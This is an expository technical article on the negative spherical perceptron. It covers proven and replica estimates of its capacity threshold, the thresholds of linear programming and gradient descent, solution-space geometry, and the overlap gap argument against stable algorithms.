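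As u approaches 1, the ratio tends to the replica-symmetric bound. For very negative κ, the best u is several times |κ|. The exponential is then close to zero for most violated constraints and equal to one for satisfied ones, so the denominator is close to Φ(κ). The numerator is close to log|κ| plus a smaller term, and the bound matches the asymptotic formula.

For mildly negative margins, the exponential does not improve on the replica-symmetric bound. Stojnic finds an improvement only when κ is below about −0.622, whereas Montanari and colleagues state that their bound is strictly better for every negative κ. An expansion of the formula near u = 1 supports Stojnic, because the ratio falls below its starting value there only if the variance of (κ − G)_+² is less than twice its mean, which is true only when κ is below about −0.622.

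### The numbers at κ = −1.5 and κ = −3

Evaluating each expression at two margins shows that κ must be extremely negative before the asymptotic formula is accurate.

| Examples per dimension | κ = −1.5 | κ = −3 |
|---|---|---|
| Asymptotic formula, log\|κ\|/Φ(κ) | 6.1 | 814 |
| Linear programming threshold, 1/Φ(κ) | 15.0 | 741 |
| Second-moment lower bound, δ_lb | about 12 | about 1,360 |
| Exponential Gordon bound, δ_ub | 37.4 | about 2,530 |
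| Replica-symmetric bound, δ_RS | 43.8 | about 4,900 |

At κ = −1.5 the asymptotic formula is far too low to be useful. It gives a limit of about 6 examples per dimension, but a linear program finds solutions up to 15, which is the best proven lower bound. The second-moment bound is also weak here. At κ = −1 the asymptotic formula gives a threshold of zero, since log 1 = 0.

At κ = −3, the formula gives a value well below the proven lower bound. Its accuracy improves very slowly because the correction terms shrink only logarithmically. At κ = −10, δ_ub is still about twice the formula's value, and a data set near the threshold would contain roughly 10^23 examples per dimension. Since the formula is proven as a limit, the explicit bounds are the better choice for any experiment.

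Those bounds show that at κ = −3, solutions exist up to about 1,360 examples per dimension, nearly twice the number at which the linear program stops finding them. At κ = −1.5, the two proofs leave open whether solutions exist between 15 and 37 examples per dimension, so they do not show whether the linear program fails in that range because no solutions exist.

### Later sharpenings

Stojnic's 2023 paper lowers the upper end of the range using fully lifted random duality theory, which extends the comparison with Gaussian vectors through a series of levels. Each level adds parameters to optimize, much as replica symmetry breaking adds overlap values. The first level gives the replica-symmetric bound, and a partial version of the second gives the exponential Gordon bound.

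| κ | First level | Partial second | Full second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 4.770 | 4.770 | 4.701 | 4.698 |
| −1 | 13.27 | 12.78 | 12.32 | 12.29 |
| −1.5 | 43.77 | 37.36 | 36.57 | 36.40 |
| −2 | 173.4 | 126.2 | 125.4 | 124.8 |

The values settle quickly. Stojnic puts the last improvement at about 0.1%, though in the table it is closer to 0.5% at κ = −1.5 and κ = −2. Further levels seem unlikely to move the threshold much. At κ = −1.5, δ_s would then be near the top of the proven range and far above the linear program's 15.

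These numbers are weaker evidence than the two bounds above, because the theorem behind them assumes a set-up from Stojnic's earlier work and the third level requires solving eight equations numerically. But physicists have independently studied the same threshold with the replica method, and Annesi, Malatesta and Zamponi have since calculated it with full replica symmetry breaking.

Winer and Herderschee (2025), in *A Jammed Parisi Ansatz*, calculated the probability that a solution exists at densities above the threshold, where this probability is exponentially small but not zero. The usual replica assumptions fail here, so they used a new pattern of overlaps that they had found. Their calculation agrees with earlier values of the threshold, but there is still no full proof. Stojnic (April 2026), in *Ultrametric OGP*, still described perceptrons with negative margins as an analytical challenge,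 in contrast to the well-understood positive case.

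## Linear programming on the negative perceptron

With high probability, a single linear program solves the negative perceptron when there are fewer than 1/Φ(κ) examples per dimension. This limit is about 15 at κ = −1.5 and 741 at κ = −3, whereas solving one linear equation per example works only up to 1. The model therefore satisfies the weak form of the conjecture by a wide margin. But at κ = −3, and probably at κ = −1.5, the program stops working well before solutions stop existing, so it doesn't settle the strong form.

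### The algorithm

Finding the longest vector in a polytope is hard, but finding the point that lies farthest in one given direction is a linear program. Montanari and colleagues use this to look for a solution in three steps:

1. Draw a unit vector v uniformly at random.
2. Find the θ that maximizes ⟨v, θ⟩ subject to y_i⟨x_i, θ⟩ ≥ κ for every i.
3. If θ has length at least one, divide it by its length to get a solution. If it is shorter, the attempt has failed.

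The rescaling in step 3 is safe because shrinking a vector never breaks a constraint when κ is negative. (With fewer than two examples per dimension, θ may be able to grow without limit in step 2. Any allowed θ of length one or more will then do.)

The program is also the first step of a standard method for the original non-convex problem, which is to maximize ‖θ‖² under the margin constraints and the limit ‖θ‖ ≤ 1. The Frank–Wolfe method replaces the objective with its linear approximation at the current point, then moves towards the allowed point where that approximation is largest. Suppose it starts very close to the origin, at εv. There

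‖θ‖² ≈ ε² + 2ε⟨v, θ − εv⟩,

and the only part that depends on θ is a multiple of ⟨v, θ⟩. Maximizing the approximation is therefore the same as step 2, apart from the limit on length.

One could solve the linear program again, using the answer θ_1 as the new direction. The new answer θ_2 would be at least as long as θ_1, because ⟨θ_1, θ_2⟩ ≥ ⟨θ_1, θ_1⟩. But the process can stall at a corner of the polytope that is not the farthest from the origin, and the theorem of Montanari and colleagues covers only the first step.

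Including the limit ‖θ‖ ≤ 1 in step 2 doesn't change whether the algorithm succeeds. If the best θ without the limit is shorter than one, it also satisfies the limit, so both versions return it and fail. If the best θ without the limit has length at least one, the best θ with the limit has length exactly one, so both versions succeed. Otherwise, one could move the shorter vector towards the longer one until its length reached one, which would keep every margin constraint satisfied and increase ⟨v, θ⟩ (ignoring ties). The version without the limit is a plain linear program, while the version with it is easier to analyse.

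### Why the limit is 1/Φ(κ)

Montanari and colleagues prove that the algorithm has a sharp threshold at

δ_lin(κ) = 1/Φ(κ).

Below the density δ_lin, the linear program finds a solution with high probability. Above it, the vector the program returns has norm less than one with high probability. Since the algorithm runs in polynomial time, δ_alg is at least δ_lin.

A random unit vector violates nΦ(κ) constraints on average, and the formula puts the threshold where this number equals d. With d = 100 and κ = −3, for example, the threshold is at about 74,100 examples, and a random direction violates about 100 of their constraints. The linear program can adjust d coordinates, which is roughly enough to repair d violations. This argument is only heuristic, because repairing one constraint can break another, and a proof has to control all of them together.

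The proof tests whether the limit on length lowers the program's maximum. Let M be the largest value of ⟨v, θ⟩ when ‖θ‖ ≤ 1, and M′ the largest value when ‖θ‖ ≤ 1 + ε. If M′ > M, the solution under the tighter limit must have length exactly one, because a shorter solution could be improved by moving it slightly towards the solution under the looser limit.

To calculate M, Montanari and colleagues give each constraint a multiplier α_i ≥ 0 as a penalty for violating it:

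M = max over ‖θ‖ ≤ 1 of min over α ≥ 0 of ⟨v, θ⟩ + Σ α_i (y_i⟨x_i, θ⟩ − κ)

Gordon's inequality then gives a simpler problem to compare with, as in the proof that solutions run out. That proof could use the comparison in only one direction. Here the problem is convex, so the comparison works in both directions and gives the exact limiting value of M. Among allowed vectors of length r, the largest value of ⟨v, θ⟩ tends to √F(r), where

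F(r) = r² − δ · E[(κ − rG)_+²].

By Pythagoras, the subtracted term is the squared length of the part of θ perpendicular to v. This part corrects the constraint violations, so the more a random vector of length r violates the constraints, the farther θ has to turn away from v.

Lengthening θ helps as long as F increases. Its derivative is

F′(r) = 2r · (1 − δΦ(κ/r)),

and δΦ(κ/r) is the number of constraints that a random vector of length r violates, divided by d. Longer vectors violate more constraints. If a vector of length one violates fewer than d, F is still increasing at r = 1, so M′ is greater than M and the algorithm succeeds. If it violates more than d, F reaches its peak at some shorter length. To show that the program's answer really is shorter than one in that case, Montanari and colleagues compare M with the best value in a thin shell, where θ has length between 1 − ε and 1.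 The shell is not convex, but this step needs Gordon's inequality in only one direction.

By the same formula, the solution's overlap with v just below the threshold is about 0.81 at κ = −1.5 and 0.92 at κ = −3, which correspond to angles of about 36 and 23 degrees. These angles are small, since two random directions in high dimensions are almost perpendicular. So in this range, a direction drawn without looking at the data usually has a solution fairly close to it.

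### How far short the program falls

At moderate margins, the linear program succeeds in a third to two thirds of the range where solutions seem to exist. The table compares its threshold with Stojnic's third-level values for δ_s. As κ rises to zero, both thresholds approach Cover's value of 2.

| κ | δ_lin | Estimated δ_s | Share of the range covered |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (limit) | 2 | 2 | 100% |
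| −0.5 | 3.24 | 4.70 | 69% |
| −1 | 6.30 | 12.29 | 51% |
| −1.5 | 15.0 | 36.4 | 41% |
| −2 | 44.0 | 124.8 | 35% |

At κ = −3, δ_s has been proven to lie between about 1,360 and 2,530, so the linear program covers between 29% and 54% of the range below δ_s. This comparison does not rely on Stojnic's numerical estimates.

For very negative margins, the share covered tends to zero. Dividing the asymptotic formula for δ_s by the program's threshold gives

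δ_s(κ) / δ_lin(κ) = [log|κ| / Φ(κ)] · Φ(κ) · (1 + o(1)) = (1 + o(1)) · log|κ|.

The linear program can find a solution from a random direction that violates up to d constraints, while solutions exist until a random direction violates about d·log|κ|. The extra factor arises because, as constraints are added, a few of the distinct candidates on the sphere can still satisfy all of them long after no solution remains near a random direction. Like the asymptotic formula for δ_s, this log|κ| ratio is accurate only for extremely negative κ.

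The shortfall looks much smaller when measured by the margin. Changing κ only rescales the polytope, so the theorem also gives the best margin that the program can reach at a fixed density, which is the κ for which Φ(κ) = 1/δ. At 36.4 examples per dimension, the program reaches about −1.92, compared with an estimated optimum of −1.5. The density at which the best possible margin is −3 lies between 1,360 and 2,530, and in that range the program reaches between −3.18 and −3.36. The difference shrinks further as κ falls. Far out in the tail, lowering κ by a small amount t reduces Φ(κ) by a factor of about e^(|κ|t), so a change of log(log|κ|)/|κ| makes up for the factor of log|κ|. The program is therefore a reasonable way to find a good margin on a given data set, but it gives much too low an estimate of how many examples the model can fit.

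The factor log|κ| measures the shortfall of one algorithm and does not prove a computational gap. Montanari and colleagues leave open whether a better algorithm could eliminate this shortfall, and in their experiments gradient descent found solutions beyond δ_lin. Another reason to expect improvement is that the program's success depends heavily on v, and a random v contains no information about the data. If v were already a solution, the version with the limit on length would return it, since no other vector of length at most one has an inner product of 1 with v.

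Other authors use different methods to study the limits of whole classes of algorithms. Montanari and Zhou (2024), in *Which exceptional low-dimensional projections of a Gaussian point cloud can be found*, work out what a class of iterative algorithms can achieve on Gaussian data. *Algorithmic threshold for high-dimensional projection pursuit I* (2026) includes a hardness proof for Lipschitz algorithms.

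### Labels that carry a signal

When the labels depend on the inputs, we can use the data to choose a better direction than a random one. In the linear-signal model of Montanari and colleagues, the inputs are still Gaussian, but the labels depend on a hidden unit vector θ_*. An input x_i with projection t = ⟨x_i, θ_*⟩ gets the label +1 with probability 1/(1 + e^(−t)), though their theorems also allow other increasing functions with exponential tails. The two labels are almost equally likely near the boundary t = 0, and the label becomes more predictable farther away.

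A random v is nearly perpendicular to θ_*, so the original algorithm gains almost nothing from the signal, and its threshold stays about where it was. Montanari and colleagues instead use the label-weighted mean of the data:

v = (1/n) · (y_1 x_1 + … + y_n x_n)

On average, this vector points along θ_*, with length m = E[y_i⟨x_i, θ_*⟩], which is about 0.41 for the logistic function above. The random errors in the other directions have a combined length of about 1/√δ, so v points more accurately at θ_* as the number of examples per dimension grows. The rest of the algorithm is unchanged.

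For very negative κ, both thresholds rise by an exponential factor:

| | Random labels | Linear signal |
|---|---|---|
| Solutions exist up to about | log\|κ\| / Φ(κ) | e^\|κ\| · log\|κ\| / (4Φ(κ)) |
| The program works up to at least about | 1 / Φ(κ) | e^\|κ\| / (2Φ(κ)) |

The program's new threshold follows the same rule as before, but with θ_* in place of a random direction. To violate its constraint at θ_*, an example must lie at least |κ| from the boundary and have the wrong label. An example lies that far away with probability 2Φ(κ). Its label is then wrong with probability about one half if labels are random, but only about e^(−|κ|) if they carry the signal. With the signal, an example therefore violates its constraint with probability about 2Φ(κ)e^(−|κ|), and the expected number of violations reaches d at the density in the table.

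The ratio of the two thresholds is log|κ|/2, and a rough count explains why this is half of the earlier ratio. Violations quickly become more common away from θ_*, so solutions near the limit have to stay within about 1/√|κ| of θ_*. At a resolution of 1/|κ|, that region contains about |κ|^(d/2) distinct candidates, compared with |κ|^d on the whole sphere. The logarithm of the number of candidates is therefore half as large, which halves the ratio.

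This ratio is weaker evidence about the program than the one for random labels, because the theorem guarantees that the program succeeds below its threshold but does not prove that it fails above it. The formulas are also useful only when κ is very negative. Unless κ is below about −7.4, log|κ|/2 is less than one, and the formulas would put the highest density at which solutions exist below a density at which the program finds them.

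### The program finds unusually accurate solutions

In the linear-signal model, solutions with a larger overlap with θ_* predict new labels better. Montanari and colleagues calculated the range of possible distances between a solution and θ_* at about 438 examples per dimension. The linear program's solution is close to the accurate end of that range.

It also becomes more accurate as κ becomes more negative, which is surprising, because a looser margin allows worse solutions. For large δ and very negative κ, they prove that the overlap with θ_* falls short of 1 by about

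1/(2m²δ) + 2δΦ(κ) / (κ² e^|κ|).

The first term is the error in v itself. The second is the extra error from turning away from v to satisfy the constraints, and it vanishes as the margin loosens. So the accuracy comes mainly from the averaging that produced v. At 438 examples per dimension, the first term is about 0.007, so the solution is about 0.12 from θ_*.

Chen and El Alaoui (2026), in *How abundant are good interpolators?*, study the same logistic model and another in which each class is a Gaussian cloud around its own centre. They prove that if the number of examples per dimension is small enough, all but an exponentially small fraction of the solutions have almost the same overlap with the hidden direction, and so almost the same accuracy. In their simulations at κ = 0 in 3,000 dimensions, both the linear program and gradient descent were clearly more accurate than a typical solution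 at every density tested, up to one example per dimension. Solutions this accurate therefore make up an exponentially small fraction of the total.

The difference is largest when the model is most overparametrized. For small δ, a typical solution's overlap with the hidden direction is at most of order δ. Chen and El Alaoui use the results of Montanari and colleagues to show that the program's overlap is of order √δ for very negative κ. At 0.01 examples per dimension, these two orders are 0.01 and 0.1, ignoring constants. Heuristically, n examples span only n of the d dimensions. The mean vector v lies in that span, but a typical solution has only about √δ of its length there, and the rest of it points in directions about which the data contain no information.

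This seems to contradict an earlier paper by Theisen, Klusowski and Mahoney (2020), *Good Classifiers are Abundant in the Interpolating Regime*, which found that the overwhelming majority of perfect fits have a very small test error compared with the worst case. Chen and El Alaoui confirm its conjecture that the error of a random perfect fit concentrates around one value. But they trace its more optimistic conclusion to a hidden assumption that holds only if the distance between the two class centres grows with the dimension. Typical solutions are good in that case, but when the distance is fixed and there are few examples per dimension, good solutions are very rare, and simple algorithms still find them. An algorithm that reaches zero training error is therefore not just picking at random from a large set of solutions, and the size of that set is a poor guide to which solution it will find.

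## Gradient descent on the negative perceptron

Gradient descent solves the negative perceptron at densities well above the limit of the linear program, but experiments published in 2025 suggest that it fails at some densities where solutions still exist. At κ = −0.5, gradient descent probably works over about nine tenths of the range in which solutions exist, compared with about seven tenths for the linear program. No theorem gives the threshold for gradient descent, so the nine-tenths estimate depends on simulations and on non-rigorous calculations of δ_s.

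### A loss with its minimum at infinity

Gradient descent needs a training error that changes smoothly with θ. The number of violated constraints is no use, because a small step usually leaves it unchanged. Montanari and colleagues instead allow θ to have any length and minimize

R(θ) = (1/n) · Σ ℓ(y_i⟨x_i, θ⟩ − κ‖θ‖)

Here ℓ is a positive function that decreases to zero. The paper's experiments use the logistic loss, ℓ(u) = log(1 + e^(−u)). The input to ℓ is the length of θ times the amount by which its direction exceeds the margin κ on example i, so the input is negative if the direction violates that constraint.

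Suppose some direction exceeds the margin by at least 0.1 on every example. If θ has length 10 in this direction, the loss on each example is at most 0.31, and at length 100 it is at most 0.00005. The training error R(θ) approaches zero as θ grows in this direction but never reaches it. If a direction instead violates one constraint by 0.1, the loss on that example is about 10 at length 100 and keeps rising with length. The minimum therefore lies at infinity, and θ approaches it only along directions that exceed the margin on every example. Once R(θ) falls below (log 2)/n, θ meets every constraint, because a single violated constraint would contribute at least that much.

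This training error is convex for κ ≥ 0 but not for negative κ, so with negative κ the search may get stuck in local minima at finite length.

Each step adds a weighted sum of the vectors y_i x_i to θ and pushes θ outwards along its current direction. The weight of an example is 1/(1 + e^u), where u is its input to ℓ. Suppose κ = −1.5, and one example has projection −2 on the direction of θ, which violates its constraint, while another has projection 0. When θ has length 1, their weights are 0.62 and 0.18. At length 20, they are almost 1 and about 10^(−13). Early steps therefore depend on all the data, and later ones almost entirely on violated constraints. The linear program has no such feedback because it keeps its initial random direction.

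### What the theorem leaves unproved

Montanari and colleagues prove that gradient descent on this loss finds a good direction if its iterates diverge. They assume that the learning rate is small enough and that ℓ has a bounded, Lipschitz derivative that decays exponentially, as it does for the logistic loss. Under these assumptions, if the length of θ tends to infinity, the smallest projection of θ/‖θ‖ is at least κ in the limit.

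With the logistic loss and a small learning rate, the total loss over all examples stays below some constant C. If θ has length s and its direction violates an example's constraint by v, that example's loss is at least sv. So v is at most C/s, which tends to zero as s grows.

The theorem does not prove that the iterates diverge, at any density. Proving this is the hard part, because the iterates can diverge only if the data set has a solution, so a proof of divergence up to some δ would also prove that solutions exist up to that δ. The theorem also does not bound the number of steps, and it allows the margin to approach κ from below without ever reaching it. Much more is known for linearly separable data, where gradient descent on the ordinary logistic loss converges to the direction with the largest possible margin.

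### Beyond the linear program

Montanari and colleagues tested how often gradient descent succeeds on random labels. They started each run from a random vector of length one, used a learning rate of 0.05, and stopped as soon as the direction of θ reached the margin κ.

The experiments at κ = −1.5 used 50, 100 and 200 dimensions, with 1,000 random data sets for each combination of n and d. The densities ran from below the linear program's threshold of 15 examples per dimension up to the proven upper bound on δ_s, about 37. As the density rose, both algorithms went from almost always succeeding to almost always failing, and the drop was steeper for larger d. The linear program's drop occurred near the density its theorem predicts, which suggests that even these small systems are a fair guide to larger ones. Gradient descent's drop occurred at a clearly higher density. Since every successful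 run produces a solution, this is also evidence that solutions exist above 15 examples per dimension, which the proven bounds at this margin don't show.

At κ = −3, Montanari and colleagues used 25, 50 and 100 dimensions and 400 data sets per setting. Data sets near the threshold have up to hundreds of thousands of examples, so they switched to stochastic gradient descent with batches of 1,000. Its success rate dropped somewhere between 1,360 and 2,530 examples per dimension, at least 1.8 times the linear program's threshold of 741. But 1,360 and 2,530 are also the proven bounds on δ_s, so the researchers could not rule out that stochastic gradient descent succeeds up to δ_s.

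It would be useful to know whether gradient descent also falls short by a factor of log|κ| at very negative margins, as the linear program does. Simulations are unlikely to settle this, because even the linear program's threshold is about 3.5 million examples per dimension at κ = −5.

### Evidence that gradient descent stops early

To tell whether gradient descent misses solutions, one needs a sharper value of δ_s. Annesi, Malatesta and Zamponi (2025), in *Exact full-RSB SAT/UNSAT transition in infinitely wide two-layer neural networks*, calculated it with full replica symmetry breaking, which allows a continuous range of overlaps between solutions. Solving the equations directly at the threshold is difficult, so they approached it from below:

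1. At a given δ, compute the "reduced pressure", which measures how fast the volume of solutions shrinks as the margin tightens.
2. Repeat this at higher densities. The pressure should grow like 1/(δ_s − δ), so its inverse should fall to zero along a straight line.
3. Fit the line and read off the density where it reaches zero.

The paper calls the result exact, but it depends on the replica method and on an unproven scaling law in step 2. Stojnic's separate calculation gives 4.70 at κ = −0.5 and 36.4 at κ = −1.5.

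Annesi and colleagues then ran gradient descent at these two margins with a logistic loss and a learning rate of 1. They used 1,000 to 4,000 dimensions at κ = −0.5 and 100 to 300 at κ = −1.5, and allowed up to two million passes through the data. They let the length of the weight vector vary and normalized the vector only when counting errors, which worked better than normalizing after every step. At both margins, the drop in success rate was sharper in higher dimensions and occurred clearly below their value of δ_s. They conclude that gradient descent has an algorithmic gap whether or not typical solutions have an overlap gap, which is a range of overlaps not found between pairs of such solutions.

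This is better evidence than the earlier experiments, whose results at κ = −1.5 could be compared only with a proven range of 15 to 37. One weakness is the limit on training time. *Force balance controls the relaxation time of the gradient descent algorithm* (2019) reports that gradient descent on the perceptron slows down without bound as δ approaches the threshold from below, because the forces from different constraints nearly cancel. *Introduction to the dynamics of disordered systems* (2022) describes the same slowdown at gradient descent's own threshold, which can be lower than δ_s when κ is negative. Some runs that Annesi and colleagues counted as failures might therefore have succeeded with more time. Two million passes is a generous limit, but a convincing measurement would also show how the drop moves as the limit increases.

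The value of δ_s is also uncertain. If the replica value were too high, some of the apparent gap would contain no solutions. This seems unlikely to explain the whole gap, because Stojnic's successive estimates had almost stopped changing.

In an earlier paper, Baldassi and colleagues reached the opposite conclusion. They ran stochastic gradient descent and a message-passing method called focusing belief propagation in 1,000 dimensions. The highest densities they could solve came close to their estimate of δ_s, which allowed two overlap values. They expected further corrections to lower that estimate considerably, so they suggested that algorithms probably reach δ_s. The corrections turned out to be small, at least at the two margins that Annesi and colleagues tested. The highest density solved in a finite system can also overstate what an algorithm usually solves, because a few data sets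 may be unusually easy. Annesi and colleagues' result is more convincing for gradient descent, but it doesn't cover focusing belief propagation, and they leave open whether smarter algorithms could reach δ_s. Their experiments therefore don't refute the strong form of the conjecture, which needs only one efficient algorithm that works up to δ_s. They also didn't test κ = −3, where the question remains as Montanari and colleagues left it.

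### The same test on a two-layer network

Annesi and colleagues found a similar shortfall in a small neural network called the tree-committee machine. Each hidden unit receives a separate block of the input, and its output goes through an activation function. The predicted label is the sign of a fixed-weight sum of the results. Only the first-layer weights are adjustable, and each hidden unit's weights form a vector of fixed length. The margin is zero, so the non-convexity comes from the activation function.

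The constraint density is the number of examples divided by the number of adjustable weights. The table gives δ_s for very wide networks under three assumptions about the overlaps between solutions.

| Activation function | One overlap value | Two values | Continuous range |
|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU | 2.934 | 2.664 | 2.650 |
| Tanh | 2.356 | 2.306 | 2.305 |
| Erf | 2.451 | 2.375 | 2.373 |
| Swish | 2.424 | 2.386 | 2.384 |

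All four activation functions let the network fit more examples per weight than a linear activation, which would give Cover's threshold of 2. Assuming a single overlap value overestimates the ReLU threshold by about 11%, which would make any algorithm look worse than it is. Allowing two values removes almost all of this error.

For ReLU networks with 100 hidden units and 1,000 to 4,000 weights, gradient descent again stopped below δ_s. Normalizing the weights after every step worked better here. The evidence is somewhat weaker than for the perceptron, because training was capped at 100,000 passes and the networks were far from the limit the theory describes, in which each hidden unit has a very large number of inputs. In the smallest networks, each had only ten.

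### Typical solutions and the ones algorithms find

Where gradient descent stops may depend on which solutions it can reach. Like the linear program, it may find solutions that are much rarer than typical ones, where "typical" means the kind that a uniform random draw would almost always give.

Baldassi and colleagues compared typical and rarer solutions by calculating local entropy, which measures the volume of other solutions at a given distance from a chosen one. In the negative perceptron, even typical solutions have other solutions at every distance, so none is isolated. Solutions that exceed the required margin lie in denser regions. These robust solutions are exponentially rarer than typical ones, but the minima of the logistic loss lie in similarly dense regions. At κ = −0.5 and three examples per dimension, the local entropy around solutions found by stochastic gradient descent closely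 matched that calculated for these minima.

As δ increases, the region of robust solutions breaks up. At κ = −0.5, Baldassi and colleagues put this transition at about 4.2 examples per dimension. They checked it by running stochastic gradient descent several times on the same data in 2,000 dimensions and following the shortest path on the sphere between pairs of solutions. At low δ, these paths had almost no errors. Near δ = 4.2, errors began to appear, which suggests that different runs ended in separate regions. Longer, curved paths without errors might still connect those regions.

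Stochastic gradient descent gets past this transition when the weights are continuous, although no known algorithm does in the corresponding model with binary weights. If full gradient descent also gets past it, the 2025 experiments imply that its threshold at κ = −0.5 is between about 4.2 and 4.70, so it would cover at least 89% of the range below δ_s, compared with 69% for the linear program. This is a rough estimate because the experiments used different loss functions and the value of 4.2 is approximate.

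Algorithms can also find typical solutions when δ is low enough. *Sampling through algorithmic diffusion in non-convex perceptron problems* (Straziota, Demyanenko et al., 2025) studies a process that gradually turns random noise into a solution. According to the paper's replica calculation, this process samples solutions almost uniformly throughout the replica-symmetric region, where a single overlap value describes the solution set. Gradient descent therefore tends toward robust solutions for some reason other than the rest being impossible to find.

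### A star-shaped solution set

At low densities, the robust solutions form a core that is connected to almost every other solution by a straight path that breaks no constraints. Annesi, Lauditi and colleagues (2023) showed this with a replica calculation in *The star-shaped space of solutions of the spherical negative perceptron*. A set is star-shaped if it contains at least one point from which straight paths to every other point stay inside the set. On the sphere, a straight path is the shortest arc.

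A short calculation shows why the core consists of robust solutions. Suppose θ_1 only just meets the margin κ, θ_2 has a larger margin k, and their overlap is p. A mixture of the two vectors is shorter than one, so it has to be stretched back to the sphere, and stretching makes negative projections worse. The arc between them still satisfies every constraint as long as

k ≥ κp.

If both vectors only just meet the margin, then k = κ. Since κ is negative, the condition would require p to be at least 1, which is impossible for two different solutions. This agrees with the replica result that the direct path between two typical solutions always crosses a region with errors. A more robust θ_2 can satisfy the condition. At κ = −0.5 and one example per dimension, the 2023 paper finds that any solution with a margin above about −0.171 has an error-free direct path to almost every typical one. By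 the formula above, this margin corresponds to an overlap of about 0.34. Two typical solutions are therefore still connected, by a path through the core.

A larger region of fairly robust solutions surrounds the core, and the direct path between any two solutions in this region is free of errors. Stochastic gradient descent on the logistic loss tends to end there. In experiments by Annesi and colleagues, the direct path between solutions from separate runs had no errors as soon as the runs reached zero training error.

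Other algorithms end in different parts of the set. The classic perceptron algorithm, which corrects one violated constraint at a time, found less robust solutions when its learning rate was small. As δ increased, these solutions were the first to lose their direct connection to the core. Solutions from simulated annealing, a slow random search that approximates typical solutions, lost it near the end of the replica-symmetric region. Solutions from stochastic gradient descent stayed connected until about the density where the robust region breaks up.

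The star shape helps explain why fitting is easy at low densities, but it doesn't give gradient descent's threshold. The analytical result holds only in the replica-symmetric region, and stochastic gradient descent still finds solutions at densities where the direct paths from those solutions to the core are broken. Annesi, Malatesta and Zamponi suggest that the threshold depends on when highly atypical solutions become inaccessible, but they do not calculate that point.

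### Why no theory predicts the threshold

Calculating the threshold requires following gradient descent through time, whereas the replica method describes only the set of solutions. Physicists do this with dynamical mean-field theory, which replaces the many interacting coordinates with a few representative random processes as d grows. Each process depends on its own past, and its statistics must agree with the forces that produce it. To find the threshold, one would have to solve the resulting equations over very long times and determine when the training error reaches zero. *Introduction to the dynamics of disordered systems* notes that this is technically harder for the perceptron than for the p-spin model, a standard test case with a random polynomial energy. Numerical solutions for the perceptron existed by 2022, when *Gradient descent dynamics and the jamming transition in infinite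 dimensions* acknowledged Pierfrancesco Urbani for sharing some that were unpublished.

One alternative is to count the local minima of the training error and find the density at which bad ones appear. But the count includes many minima that gradient descent may never visit. Urbani (2024), in *Statistical physics of complex systems*, argues that it is hard to know which minima matter for a given algorithm. Urbani also doubts that a full solution of gradient descent would settle the wider question, since practitioners rarely use pure gradient descent to solve such problems.

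Recent mathematical work has made more progress on whole classes of algorithms. *Algorithmic threshold for high-dimensional projection pursuit I* determines exactly what the best Lipschitz algorithm can achieve on Gaussian data. Lipschitz algorithms include many gradient-based methods, so the result gives an upper limit for gradient descent when the number of steps does not grow with the dimension. Gradient descent could still fall well short of this limit, and the limit may not apply to runs of two million passes in a few hundred dimensions.

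## How a gap between solutions blocks stable algorithms

Gradient descent seems to miss some solutions of the negative perceptron, but another fast algorithm might still find them. One way to rule out many algorithms is to prove that there is a gap between solutions, meaning that any two are either very similar or very different. A stable algorithm, whose output changes little when its input changes little, cannot reliably find such solutions. Nobody appears to have proved that the negative perceptron has such a gap. Some easy problems have one, so a gap does not show that every fast algorithm fails.

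### Why P versus NP doesn't help

The conjecture that P ≠ NP concerns only worst-case inputs, but finding large cliques also seems hard when the input is random. Suppose a club has N people, and each pair are friends with probability 1/2. The largest clique, a group whose members are all friends with one another, almost always has about 2 log₂ N members. In 1976 Richard Karp presented a simple algorithm that finds a clique about half that size. Gamarnik (*Turing in the shadows of Nobel and Abel*, 2025) reports that nobody had improved on it in almost 50 years.

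For arbitrary friendships, no polynomial-time algorithm can guarantee a clique within a factor of N^(1−ε) of the largest, for any fixed ε > 0, unless P = NP. Karp's algorithm gets within a factor of two on random friendships, so this theorem can't explain why progress stopped at that factor. A proof that any algorithm for random inputs could be turned into one for all inputs would be better evidence that the random problem is hard. Such proofs exist for a few problems, including one about short vectors in lattices, but Gamarnik (2021), in *The Overlap Gap Property*, considers a proof of this kind for cliques out of reach of existing techniques, so researchers rule out classes of algorithms instead.

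### The overlap gap property

The overlap of two solutions measures how alike they are. For unit vectors, it is the inner product ⟨θ, θ′⟩, which is 1 if they are identical and 0 if they are perpendicular. A problem has the overlap gap property if, for some q_1 < q_2, no two solutions have an overlap between q_1 and q_2. Some pairs must also have an overlap below the gap, since otherwise all the solutions could be alike. In optimization problems, every candidate close enough to the optimum counts as a solution.

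Large cliques have such a gap if we measure overlap by the number of shared members. Consider cliques with α log₂ N members. By a formula in Gamarnik's 2021 survey, the expected number of pairs that share x log₂ N members is roughly

2^[(log₂ N)² · (x²/2 − x + 2α − α²)].

For α = 1.72, the exponent is negative when x is between about 0.81 and 1.19, so the graph almost never contains two cliques of this size that share between about 0.81 log₂ N and 1.19 log₂ N members.

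### The argument step by step

An algorithm is stable if, with high probability, its outputs on sufficiently similar inputs are close. If the algorithm makes random choices, it must make the same ones on both inputs. Suppose a stable algorithm always finds cliques with 1.72 log₂ N members.

1. Draw a random club. Then take the pairs of people one at a time and decide afresh, by a fair coin toss, whether they are friends. Every club in this sequence has the same distribution, and each differs from the one before it in at most one friendship. By the end, the friendships are independent of the original ones.
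2. Run the algorithm on every club in the sequence.
3. Count how many members each clique shares with the first one. The count starts at 1.72 log₂ N. It ends at no more than about 0.48 log₂ N, because large cliques in independent clubs have little in common.
4. Suppose stability keeps each change in the count below 0.38 log₂ N, which is the width of the gap. The count then can't jump over the gap, so at some point it must lie between 0.81 log₂ N and 1.19 log₂ N.
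5. No such pair of cliques exists, so the algorithm must have failed on at least one club.

Step 5 compares cliques from two different clubs, so a gap within a single club is not enough. It requires the ensemble version of the property, which rules out intermediate overlaps between solutions of any two inputs in the sequence. For cliques, redrawing a fraction ρ of the pairs changes x²/2 in the exponent to (1 − ρ)x²/2, which lowers the exponent and widens the gap. Once ρ exceeds about 0.16, no pair of cliques has an overlap above the gap, and a stable algorithm would have to cross the gap before then.

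The same argument works for fitting problems with Gaussian inputs. If X and X′ are independent data sets, then √(1 − s)·X + √s·X′ has the same distribution as X for every s between 0 and 1. Raising s from 0 to 1 in small steps turns X into X′.

### Why more solutions give sharper thresholds

For cliques, the argument using pairs works only above about 1.71 log₂ N members, whereas known algorithms find cliques only up to log₂ N. Between these sizes, two cliques can have any overlap. To cover this range, researchers look for a band of overlaps such that no m solutions have all their pairwise overlaps inside it. If no pair has an overlap in the band, no larger group can have all its overlaps there, so increasing m can only extend the range the argument covers.

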